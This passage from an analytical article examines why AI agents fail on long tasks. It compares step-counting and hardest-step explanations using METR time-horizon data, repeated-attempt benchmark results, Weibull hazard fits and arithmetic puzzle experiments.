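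These versions predict different results if somebody shortens a task by removing routine work at random. In the pool model, cutting the 50 subtasks to 25 raises the success rate from 36% to 60%, because some of the removed subtasks would have been impossible for the agent. If the task has a single hard step, removing the algebra doesn't change the success rate.

Hints would also have different effects. If a task has one hard step, an agent that is given the solution to that step should succeed. In the pool model, solving one impossible subtask for the agent would raise its success rate on 50-subtask tasks from 36% to 74%. But a task with 200 subtasks would contain four impossible ones on average, and the same help would turn only about 7% of failures into successes. So even if a single hard step explains most failures on moderately long tasks, very long tasks may have several, each enough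 to cause failure on its own.

Taken literally, the single-step version does not explain why success rates fall as tasks get longer. If the hard step's difficulty did not depend on task length, an agent that could do the hard step in 60% of tasks would pass 60% of ten-minute tasks and 60% of ten-hour tasks. To explain the decline, either harder steps must be more common in longer tasks, or the single-step version must be combined with the pool model. The combination would produce a hazard rate that falls with task length, because some failures would come from a step that every task has, however short.

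### What the hard steps might be

One possible reason that Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote METR's 2025 paper, gives in *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* is that longer tasks require more judgement, or taste. A one-minute programming task might be to write a ten-line function or a simple database query, and the result is easy to check. An eight-hour task usually involves design decisions. A month-long one may involve talking to the people who want the software, or writing code that others can maintain, which is hard to check automatically. METR's long tasks are scored automatically, but Chan thinks taste still matters in them, for instance when an agent has to improve an experiment's design over several rounds.

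Another candidate is narrow expertise. Many of METR's long tasks are cryptography or machine learning problems requiring practical know-how that is hard to find with a search engine. This candidate best fits the idea of a single impassable step, since an agent that doesn't know the technique can't make up for it by being careful. But Chan doubts that it explains much in METR's results, because models seem to know a lot about these fields. It may matter more in other kinds of work.

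Chan thinks people often neglect the management of time and resources. An agent can write a short script in one go, but to get the best score in an eight-hour machine-learning experiment, it has to decide how to use the remaining hours and computing power, and when to give up on an approach. Models are poor at judging how long things take, and they often persist with an approach that isn't working. They have improved in at least one respect. When Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs, they attributed 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating failed actions, but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model.

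Time management doesn't fit well into a model that divides tasks into subtasks, because it applies to the whole run and a five-minute task barely requires it. If agents lack this skill, length directly makes tasks harder, and splitting a project into short pieces would help only if someone else did the planning. Taste is similar, since a poor design decision in the first hour may cause problems in the seventh.

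Chan wrote the list quickly and gives no measurements of which explanations matter most. The list also includes two explanations based on accumulated errors. One is that models make random errors at each step, and the other is that they do worse after seeing their own mistakes. Chan considers random errors "definitely part of the explanation", but warns against simply assuming that the chance of failure stays constant throughout a task.

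Hard steps could also be much smaller than a design decision. Arbuzov and colleagues describe "key tokens", which are single words or parts of words. On their account, most slips in generated text, such as a poor choice of synonym, have no later effect. After a mistake at a key token, however, the model keeps writing text that is consistent with the mistake, so the text remains fluent. They cite a finding that a model's error in predicting the 9% of tokens that depend most on distant text has a correlation of about −0.96 with its performance on other tasks, while the correlation for the other 91% is close to zero.

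This is good evidence that a minority of tokens matters much more than the rest. It is weaker evidence that those tokens are hard, because a token can depend on something many pages back and still be easy to get right. The formula also multiplies the success rates of all the key tokens, so the chance of success still falls as their number grows, though there are far fewer of them than tokens overall. If a model is much worse at one key token than at the others, that token mostly decides the outcome.

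### Why length predicts failure

The most obvious objection to the hardest-subtask view is that task length predicts failure so well, which seems odd if failure comes from difficulty. Kwa and colleagues plotted average success rates against the logarithm of human completion time and found that a straight line fit with an *R*² of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

Longer tasks are more likely to include a hard step, partly because, as Sourbut argues, they contain more subtasks. Hard steps also take people time, which limits how hard a short task can be, at least for people. If an expert needs three hours to work out how to attack a hash function, no ten-minute task can contain that step.

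The way researchers choose tasks strengthens the connection between length and difficulty. METR tries to exclude long tasks that split easily into short ones, which removes many of the tasks that are long but easy throughout. One of the 18 scales in *General Scales*, Volume, depends only on how long a fully competent person would need. Ten simple additions marked as a single question have more volume than one addition, but they require no more mathematical ability. Even so, volume tended to rise with the other demands in the paper's 20 benchmarks of exam-style questions. Length may therefore predict failure partly because longer tasks tend to be harder.

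These replies explain how length could predict failure without causing it, but they don't show that this happens. Better evidence comes from differences between tasks of the same length. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. At a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks. A defender of the step-counting view can say that messy tasks carry more risk at each step, but then the kind of step explains much of the failure.

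In the talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Ududec, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, studied what METR's curves leave unexplained. For each model and task, Ududec took the difference between the actual success rate and the rate METR's formula predicts from the task's length. The tasks formed groups whose differences rose and fell together from model to model. If length captured everything important, the differences would look like random noise.

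Ududec then tried a more flexible step-counting model, in which risk can grow faster or slower than task length. This explained similar groups among the AI models, but the groups of tasks remained. Tasks that share a hard step would form such groups, because an AI model that can do the step would do unexpectedly well on all of them. Tasks that are near-copies of one another would also form groups, and METR's suite includes families of related tasks. Ududec doesn't know which explanation is right.

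### Why agents sometimes fail steps they usually pass

The strict threshold model also wrongly implies that an agent always gets the same result on the same task. Even where hard steps stand out clearly, as in the puzzle experiments of *LEAD* (2026), agents pass some of them on some attempts and fail them on others.

The usual reply is to replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one, using the same S-shaped function σ as METR's formula:

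$$P(\text{pass subtask } i) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(a - d_i)\big)$$

The agent now passes half the time when a subtask's difficulty equals the agent's ability, and β again sets how steeply the chance of passing changes. *General Scales* defines ability in this way. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, so it has an even chance on questions that require that level of knowledge and nothing more demanding. Some of the study's curves are steep, such as the one for attention, and others are much flatter, such as the one for knowledge of social sciences, where models fail some easy questions and pass some hard ones.

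This reply makes the view more realistic, but it also allows small errors to matter again. For example, a task might have one hard step, which the agent passes half the time, and 100 routine steps. If β(*a* − *d*) is 10 for the routine steps, the agent fails each of them about once in 22,000 attempts and completes the whole task 50% of the time. Nearly all its failures happen at the hard step. If β(*a* − *d*) is 5, the agent fails each routine step 0.7% of the time, gets through all 100 of them only 51% of the time and completes the task 26% of the time. The routine steps cause about as many failures as the hard one. The hardest-subtask view therefore requires both that some steps are hard and that the others are so far within the agent's ability that even hundreds of them add little risk.

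Retries also add variation. An agent that has a 10% chance of solving a hard step on each try, and has time for seven independent tries, will solve it about 52% of the time, so it may complete the task in about half its runs even though it is bad at the step. Sourbut allows for borderline subtasks of this kind, where the agent sometimes happens on the right approach, and suspects that extra time to reason helps most on these.

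Extra attempts help only if they don't all go wrong in the same way. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish between gaps in knowledge, which produce the same error in every attempt, and slips in reasoning, which vary between attempts. When errors vary, taking the most common answer can remove many of them. In one experiment that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, this raised a model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points without retraining. Taking the most common answer doesn't help when the model lacks a fact it needs. But they have no way to tell in advance which kind of error a model will make, and can only see afterwards whether more attempts helped.

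## What repeated attempts at the same task reveal

Repeated attempts at each task can show whether an agent has an even chance of succeeding on every task or always fails the same ones, which a success curve can't show. Several benchmarks now publish results from repeated attempts.

### Why an average success rate fits both views

In Sourbut's pool of subtasks, difficulties are independent random draws, and a share *h* of them lies beyond the agent's ability *a*. The chance that a task with *n* subtasks contains nothing beyond the agent is

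$$P(d_1 \le a,\ \dots,\ d_n \le a) = (1-h)^n$$

This is also the step-counting formula, with *h* as the chance of a fatal error at each step. Both formulas give the same success rate for every *n*, so adding more tasks to an average success curve will never help decide between the two views.

The per-task pass rate, *p*, is the share of repeated attempts at one fixed task that succeed. Independent errors give every *n*-step task the same *p*, namely (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Fixed thresholds give a share (1 − *h*)ⁿ of the tasks a *p* of 1 and the rest a *p* of 0. If an agent makes *r* independent attempts at each task, then

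$$P(\text{all } r \text{ succeed}) = \mathbb{E}[p^r], \qquad P(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1-\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^r]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over tasks. For tasks with 100 subtasks and *h* = 1%, the average success rate is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, on both views. Five attempts at each task give very different results:

| | Independent errors | Fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt succeeds | 36.6% | 36.6% |
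| At least one of five succeeds | 89.8% | 36.6% |
| All five succeed | 0.7% | 36.6% |

Real agents should fall somewhere between these columns. Tran-Truong and Le (2026) give the general rule in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. When pass rates vary between tasks, agents succeed repeatedly on the same task more often than independent errors would imply, and they succeed on a later attempt after failing less often.

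With the gradual thresholds described earlier, most pass rates would be near 0% or 100%. Suppose each task has one hard step, difficulties are spread evenly over eight points centred on the agent's ability, and β is 2. Only about a quarter of the tasks, those whose hard step is within 1.1 points of the agent's ability, then have pass rates between 10% and 90%. A constant risk per step can also give one task a 90% pass rate and another 10%, but only if the second task is 22 times as long. Comparing tasks of similar length is therefore the best way to test whether failures come from hard steps or a constant risk per step.

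### Per-task results from METR

In an online exchange about Sourbut's model, a commenter proposed looking for pass rates between 0 and 1. The commenter reported, without giving figures, that agents never pass some hard tasks and sometimes pass others.

METR describes the same pattern for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the hazard were constant, its pass rates at these lengths would all be between 40% and 63%. With METR's usual six attempts per task, all six would have the same outcome on only 3 to 7% of tasks, but METR found this on about two-thirds.

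Those thirds must come from a small number of tasks, since *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original suite. But even with ten tasks in that range, a constant hazard would almost never produce agreement on six of them.

The pattern also holds across METR's larger suite of 228 tasks and 26 models. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent and each task's pass rate matched the fitted success curve, all of a model's attempts at a task would agree about 60% of the time. This rate is high because many tasks in the suite are very easy or very hard for a given model. In the actual results, all attempts agreed 83% of the time.

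Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows how repeated attempts can test the earlier defence of the half-life, that risk is constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others. If a task of length *t* has its own hazard rate λ, the chance of four successes in a row is

$$\left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^4 = e^{-\lambda(4t)}$$

which is also the chance of one success on an equally risky task four times as long. So the horizon for four straight successes should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, however much λ varies between tasks, provided long tasks aren't riskier per minute than short ones. With fixed thresholds, the two horizons would be equal. Zhao cites estimates by Merlet Echavarría that the four-success horizon is 2.33 times shorter on one version of METR's suite and 2.39 times shorter on another, averaged over models.

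These ratios fall between the two predictions. Constant risk within each task could explain them only if longer tasks also tend to be riskier per minute, which brings back the problem that longer tasks are also harder. Attempts that fail together for an outside reason, such as a fault in the testing system, would also lower the ratio. Zhao checked whether attempts launched together agreed more often than attempts launched separately, and found no clear sign that they did. But in simulations with a modest extra correlation of 0.1, this check detected the problem at most 13% of the time.

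Successive models provide another comparison. In a note for METR (2026), Alex Barry lists the six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always pass, with the pass rates of its successor, Opus 4.6:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two options does worse | 0% | 0% |
| Finding a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Getting a model to solve programming-contest problems | 25% | 100% |
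| Predicting how performance scales with model size | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's damaged embedding | 50% | 100% |

The newer model's estimated horizon is about two and a half times the older model's. If the hazard is constant, dividing it by that factor would raise a 25% pass rate to about 57%. These jumps are larger than that, so they look more like the result of getting past particular obstacles than of a general fall in small errors. However, the last four tasks all involve optimising machine-learning systems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. Choosing tasks that the older model had failed also makes the newer one look better by comparison, because some of those failures were bad luck.

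### Other benchmarks

An early result came from τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents deal with simulated customers. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but passed only 25% of tasks on all eight attempts. If every task had carried the same risk of failure, it would have passed about 2% of them all eight times. The figure would have stayed at 61% if the agent had always passed some tasks and always failed the rest.

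Current agents are more consistent. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks. In each task, the agent had to find and repair security flaws in a real code repository without being told what the flaws were. The table compares two leading agents' results with those expected if each agent were equally likely to succeed at every task, rounded to whole tasks.

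| | Passed all four times | Passed one to three times | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| Same chance on every task (64.2%) | 42 | 203 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 132 | 66 | 52 |
| Same chance on every task (67.1%) | 51 | 196 | 3 |

Some tasks probably need more steps than others, so success rates would vary somewhat even if every step were equally risky. The benchmark has no human completion times to correct for this. But task lengths would have to differ greatly to explain so many tasks at each extreme.

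These results can also be used to estimate roughly how many failures greater consistency could prevent. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 64.2% of attempts and passed 72.8% of the tasks at least once. If it always passed the tasks it had shown it could pass, its success rate would rise by 8.6 percentage points, removing 24% of its failures. The same calculation gives 37% for Claude Opus 5.5. The other failures were on tasks that the agent never passed in four attempts. With more attempts, the agents would pass some of those tasks at least once, so the true shares are probably higher.

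Agents also differ in which tasks they never pass. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra passed 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. There were only 20 tasks that none of the 11 agents ever passed. The weaker agents tended to gain more from retries. GLM 5.3 gained the most, passing 42.0% of tasks on a single attempt and 63.6% at least once in four attempts.

*GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can program the rules of games, found a similar mixture. Qwen-3.8-Max succeeded on 45.4% of attempts. Over three attempts at each task, it passed 62.5% of the tasks at least once and 27.8% every time. If every task had carried the same risk of failure, those figures would have been 84% and 9%. Two agents with the same average can also have different mixtures of failures. GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 both averaged 34.7%, but GLM-5.2 passed 22.2% of tasks all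 three times and Kimi-K3 passed 15.3%.

More attempts at each task show whether reliable successes last. In *Bank-World* (2026), Claude Opus attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. It passed six tasks on every attempt, 11 on some and eight on none. Averaged over tasks, the chance of passing four out of four attempts was 27.2%, and the chance of passing eight out of eight was 24%. If every task had carried the same risk of failure, the chance of passing all eight would have been 27.2% squared, or about 7%.

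Results on difficult tasks can look more like luck. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested an agent three times on each of 34 hard problems in operations research, such as scheduling and planning. The agent passed 11 problems at least once but only one in all three attempts. If it had a 12% chance of passing any problem on each attempt, it would also be expected to pass about 11 at least once, so the other 23 were not necessarily beyond its ability.

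### What causes the mixed results

When an agent succeeds in some attempts at a task and fails in others, the cause could be many small risks or one hard step that it sometimes gets past. Looking at individual steps helps to separate these explanations. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had 12 models carry out emergency procedures in a simulated aircraft cockpit, three times for each of 73 tasks. Of the 876 model-task pairs, 30.6% had both successes and failures. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, the researchers checked whether it had done that step in either of its other two runs of the same task. Depending on the model, 44% to 89% of the omitted steps had been done in another run, and the share was above half for 10 of the 12 models.

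Many of these omissions were therefore slips at steps the models could do, as the step-counting view predicts. But some may have occurred at hard steps that a model managed only occasionally, since a single success in another run was enough to count a step as one the model could do.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) also finds that when a model passes a task in some runs and fails it in others, the failed runs tend to drift away from the sequence of tools that successful runs use. This drift, seen across 11 model families, built up gradually over the run instead of following from one early mistake. On tasks that a model never passed, its choice of tools varied less, which the researchers interpret as the model consistently taking a wrong path.

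However, failed runs don't always follow the same path. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) scored how similar an agent's actions were in different attempts at the same task. Pairs of successful attempts averaged 0.95, and pairs of failed attempts averaged 0.40. The lower score for failed attempts could mean that the agent made different errors each time, or that it got stuck at the same step and tried different ways around it.

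Even a pass rate of zero doesn't prove that a task contains a single hard step. An agent with a 10% chance of failing at each of 50 steps would complete the task only about once in 190 attempts, so a small number of attempts would probably all fail. Repeated attempts at whole tasks show that the risk of failure differs greatly from task to task, but researchers need results for the separate steps to learn how that risk is spread within a task.

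### Tasks that only look impossible

An agent that fails a task four times out of four may still be able to do it. If its true pass rate were 50%, it would fail four times in a row about 6% of the time, and at 25% it would fail eight times in a row about 10% of the time. Published results often contain even less information. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many studies report only the average success rate, often from a single run of each task.

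*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how further attempts can help distinguish nearly impossible tasks from hard ones. A small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks on all eight attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of passing a task would still fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. But when two modified versions of the agent made another 664 attempts at the 83 tasks, only ten attempts succeeded. A 10% pass rate on every task would have produced about 66 successes. Most of these tasks were therefore very close to impossible for the agent, though perhaps few were strictly impossible.

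Broken tasks also look like hard steps, because no agent can pass a test that rejects correct answers. Kwa (METR, 2026) warns that if such faults capped measured success at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. In CWE-bench, attempts blocked by a model's safety filter count as failures, so a task that the filter always blocks looks the same as one the model can't do.

Agents can also misunderstand a task in the same way every time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that when an agent behaved consistently from run to run on hard questions, its answer was marked wrong in 52 of 61 cases. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found coding agents that repeatedly wrote nearly the same incorrect fix. Seven of its 50 tasks misled at least three of the four models, apparently because the models interpreted the request in the same way.

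*AM-Bench* (2026) deliberately removed a necessary constraint from the instructions. Agents finished the work in all three runs 67% of the time, but they never met the full requirements. They did better when the instructions were complete, so at least some failures came from missing information rather than a step beyond the agents' ability.

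## Why failure rates per hour fall as tasks get longer

Agents fail more short tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict from their results on long ones. Hamilton (2026) measured this mismatch by fitting METR's results with a Weibull curve, which has one more adjustable number than Ord's half-life:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here *S* is the success rate on tasks of length *t*, and *s* stretches or shrinks the curve. The shape parameter *k* sets how the hazard rate changes with length. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, which gives Ord's curve, rises if *k* is above 1, and falls if *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.6, for example, it drops by 24% each time the length doubles.

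Hamilton took the idea from cancer research. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person, but it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways to suppress errors in their cells. Hamilton wanted to know whether larger AI models suppress their errors in a similar way.

The fitted *k* was below 1 for every AI model, about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but *k* showed no link with model size. Hamilton warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because weak models fail so early that their curves are hard to fit. After METR released new data in February 2026, Hamilton found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus had reached roughly the human value of *s*, while people still had a lower *k*.

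The Weibull curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve. Each fitted better for seven AI models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. METR's curve usually also implies that the hazard, or failure rate per hour, falls as tasks get longer, so evidence for the fall doesn't depend on preferring the Weibull. Zhao shows that the hazard under METR's curve falls at every length whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons. With a ratio of a quarter and a 50% horizon of two hours, METR's formula gives a hazard of 0.5 per hour for the shortest tasks, 0.25 at two hours and 0.1 at eight hours.

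### What a lower k does to success rates

The table compares three agents with the same 50% horizon but different values of *k*.

| Task length | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, a lower *k* raises the success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and lowers it on shorter ones, so high reliability is much harder to reach. If the 50% horizon is two hours, the 99% horizon is 1 minute 44 seconds at *k* = 1 but only about six seconds at *k* = 0.6. At the human value of 0.37, it is less than a tenth of a second. That is absurd for people, and a good reason not to trust the curve so far from the data.

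The choice of curve greatly affects time horizons at high success rates. The Weibull and logistic curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20% and 80%, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the logistic's. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. The 50% horizon also depends somewhat on how the curve is fitted. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

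### Why Ord gave up the constant hazard

In February 2026 Ord wrote that Hamilton's analysis had changed his mind, and that agents' hazard rates probably decline "as the task goes on". The deciding evidence was that *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model. Most values of *k* were near 0.6 and had changed little over the years, while *s* had grown. The better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord, since adding an adjustable number never makes the best fit worse.

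This agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all attempted much the same tasks. Anything about METR's tasks that lowers the fitted *k* for one model would lower it for all of them. Ord also expected Claude Opus 4.5's *k* to be close to the human value, because the model had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. Its *k* was instead similar to other models' values, which puzzled Ord, and he suspected noise.

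The data also don't fully support Ord's phrase "as the task goes on", because METR's success curve compares different tasks and doesn't track an agent through a run.

### How a mixture of tasks produces a falling hazard

Suppose that an agent's hazard stays constant throughout each task. At every task length, the hazard is 2% per minute on half of the tasks and 0.1% on the other half. Someone who can't tell the two kinds of task apart would see the last two columns of this table.

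| Task length | Success on risky tasks | Success on safe tasks | Success overall | Apparent hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.05% |
| 30 minutes | 55% | 97% | 76% | 0.79% |
| 1 hour | 30% | 94% | 62% | 0.56% |
| 2 hours | 9% | 89% | 49% | 0.28% |
| 4 hours | 1% | 79% | 40% | 0.12% |

The apparent hazard falls almost ninefold because nearly all of the agent's successes on long tasks are on safe ones. At two hours, safe tasks already account for 91% of successes, so few risky tasks are left to fail as length increases further. The agent's 50% horizon is about 112 minutes. At twice that length it succeeds 41% of the time, the same rate as in the column for *k* = 0.37, even though the hazard within each task is constant.

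Zhao proves more generally that if a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6 fits the success rates, the true *k* within each task could be 0.6, or any higher number if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. It could be 1, or even 2, which would mean that the risk rises steeply during every run. More data on average success rates can't narrow this down. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, yet the fitted *k* was 0.53.

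METR's tasks of similar length differ in difficulty, as the per-task pass rates showed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that these differences change the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

The four-success horizons described earlier give an estimate of *k* within tasks. If the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve, the ordinary horizon should be 4^(1/*k*) times the four-success one. The measured ratios correspond to a *k* of about 1.6, so on this estimate the hazard rises over the course of a task. Zhao also cites an anonymous paper under review that used a different method on METR's data and also estimated *k* to be above 1.

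Zhao analyzed METR's runs in many different ways and never found clear evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. The evidence that it rises is inconsistent. When Zhao counted only pairs of runs launched at different times, the evidence for a rise was clear for all five leading models on METR's older suite and for three of five on the newer one. When Zhao kept only the newer suite's tasks with measured human times, it was clear for none of ten models.

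All these estimates assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the start, the estimated *k* will be too high. So the evidence from repeated attempts removes most of the support for the idea that the hazard falls during a run, but it doesn't show that the hazard rises.

### Fixed costs and easier stretches

Some risks come with every task, however short. When a commenter raised the falling hazard rate, Sourbut suggested that misunderstanding the instructions might be one of them. Suppose an agent misreads 10% of tasks, whatever their length, and otherwise fails at a constant 0.3% per minute. It succeeds at 87% of ten-minute tasks and 67% of 100-minute tasks. Its average failure rate is 1.35% per minute on the short tasks and 0.41% on the long ones. A Weibull curve fitted to these results would have a *k* below 1.

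Sourbut also pointed to the repetition and alternative routes described earlier, which could make long tasks easier than their length suggests. For instance, a six-hour task that involves making the same kind of change to thirty files may contain little that the agent can't do.

Timing errors could have a similar effect. If tasks recorded as one minute really take people two minutes, the failure rate per recorded minute is twice the true one. Sourbut mentioned this possibility but saw no reason to think the recorded times for short tasks were too low. Random errors in both directions would also flatten the success curve, because some tasks recorded as long would really be short, and vice versa.

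Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the fall. All of them are differences between short and long tasks, so they can lower the failure rate per hour even if agents don't become more reliable during a run.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The clearest sign that the choice of tasks shapes the curve comes from Nguyen and Fithian, who analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in October 2026. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. They used it to estimate an ability for each AI and a difficulty for each task. Their model relates average difficulty to human completion time with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend, while METR's formula uses a straight line against the logarithm of time. The model also allows tasks of equal length to differ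 in difficulty, and related tasks to be unusually hard or easy together.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the spline by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fitting. The spline did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, mostly because it predicted results better for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. It also showed that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

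A constant hazard can't produce such a flat stretch. Under a constant hazard, an agent that passes 90% of two-minute tasks should pass only 21% of thirty-minute ones, which are fifteen times as long. A single value of *k* doesn't describe the pattern well either, because the apparent hazard would have to drop almost to zero after two minutes and jump up again after thirty. It is hard to see why an agent would rarely fail during exactly that part of every run. A much more plausible explanation is that METR's thirty-minute tasks are not much harder than its two-minute ones.

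A defender of the step-counting view can reply that an agent may need about as many actions for a thirty-minute task as for a two-minute one, if people spend the extra time reading or typing. Counting the agents' actions could test this. On the hardest-subtask view, tasks in this range may require much the same abilities, and new kinds of hard step may appear only in longer tasks. That explanation fits, but nobody used it to predict where the flat stretch would be.

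Outside the flat stretch, each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds roughly the same difficulty, and both views can explain this. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the pattern will continue for tasks much longer than a day, where difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply.

### Ududec's sum of surprisals

Ududec's model multiplies the chances of success at each step but lets them differ. If πᵢ is the chance that the agent does step *i* well enough after doing the earlier ones well enough, the product can also be written with a sum:

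$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(-\ln \pi_i)\Big)$$

−ln πᵢ is the surprisal of success at step *i*. It is zero for a step that the agent always passes and grows as success becomes less likely. The surprisal is 0.01 for a step with a 99% chance of success and 0.69 for a step with a 50% chance. One step at 50% therefore lowers the chance of completing the task as much as 69 steps at 99%, and we can't tell from the total surprisal alone which of these a task contained.

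Ududec then assumes that the total surprisal grows roughly as a power of the task's length, with some noise. Without the noise, this gives Hamilton's Weibull curve, where the power is *k*. If the power is the same for every AI model, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is fixed. This would explain why the two horizons grow at the same rate, which was one of the puzzles that prompted the work.

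The fitted model includes separate terms for the AI, the task and the length. It explained the groups of similar AI models, but letting the hazard change with length was not enough to explain the groups of similar tasks.

### Do agents become safer as they work?

Hamilton interpreted the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems and become less likely to fail as they go. An engineer knows the code better on the second day of a project than on the first, and an agent that has written good tests may catch more of its later mistakes. However, repairing a fixed share of errors lowers the hazard by the same proportion throughout the run. The hazard falls over time only if the agent makes fewer errors or repairs a larger share of them as the run continues. At *k* = 0.6, the hazard at ten hours is 40% of the hazard at one hour. An agent that makes errors at a steady rate and repairs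 half of them at one hour would have to repair 80% of them at ten hours.

The lack of any trend in *k* also counts mildly against this reading. If the fall came from agents learning during a run, it should be steeper for newer models as they get better at using what they have learned. A fall caused by the mix of tasks should leave *k* about the same. The lower human *k* might reflect learning on the job, or just the mix of skill levels in METR's human data.

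Zhao tracked models' accuracy through a multi-step arithmetic task. Each problem gives a starting number and two lists. At every step, the model multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did 100 of these problems eight times each at 24 steps and at 48 steps. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when it continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also got the first 48 steps right less often when Zhao extended its problems from 48 steps to 96.

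Performance was also worse in the second half of the long problems than in the first. Qwen3-8B's average chance of completing all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than its results on the first 24 would predict if the failure rate per step had stayed constant. In this experiment, longer tasks made early steps harder, and the risk of failure grew during the run. But these were arithmetic exercises, and an agent working on real software has more opportunity to learn as it goes.

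### Splitting a long task among fresh agents

A falling hazard seems to imply that dividing a project among several agents must do worse than giving it to one. If a project is four times as long as an agent's 50% horizon and *k* = 0.6, one agent has a 20% chance of completing it. If four fresh agents each take a quarter, each has a 50% chance of succeeding, and the chance that all four succeed is only 6%. Each fresh agent starts in the risky early period, which a single agent would go through only once.

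This conclusion doesn't follow from METR's curve. In the mixture of risky and safe tasks, the agent completes 41% of tasks that take 224 minutes. If two fresh agents each did half of such a task, they would also succeed 41% of the time, because both halves of a safe task are safe and both halves of a risky task are risky. The argument's prediction of 25% comes from multiplying 50% by 50%, which wrongly treats each half as a new task drawn at random.

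Starting fresh partway through a task can even lower the failure rate. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct number at step 24. Its failure rate fell to between 1.4% and 4.6% for each block of six steps, about the same as on an ordinary 24-step problem. The new problem also had shorter lists, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the model's earlier work. The restart also required someone to supply the correct number at step 24.

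Checking the work at each handover may matter more than the fresh start. In the four-part project, if someone can recognise a failed part and have it redone, each part takes two attempts on average, so the project takes eight part-attempts. Redoing the whole project until it succeeds takes about five attempts, which is as much work as 20 parts. This calculation assumes every attempt has the same independent chance of success. If one part contains a step the agent can't do, a fresh copy of the same agent will get stuck there too.

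## Puzzle experiments in which every step is known

In a puzzle with a known solution, researchers can count the steps and measure how often a model gets each one right. The experiments in this section also give the model the plan, so they measure only how well the model carries it out.

### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The list stayed in view, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge.

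The team first tested models that answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result, which doesn't fit with an almost perfect first turn.

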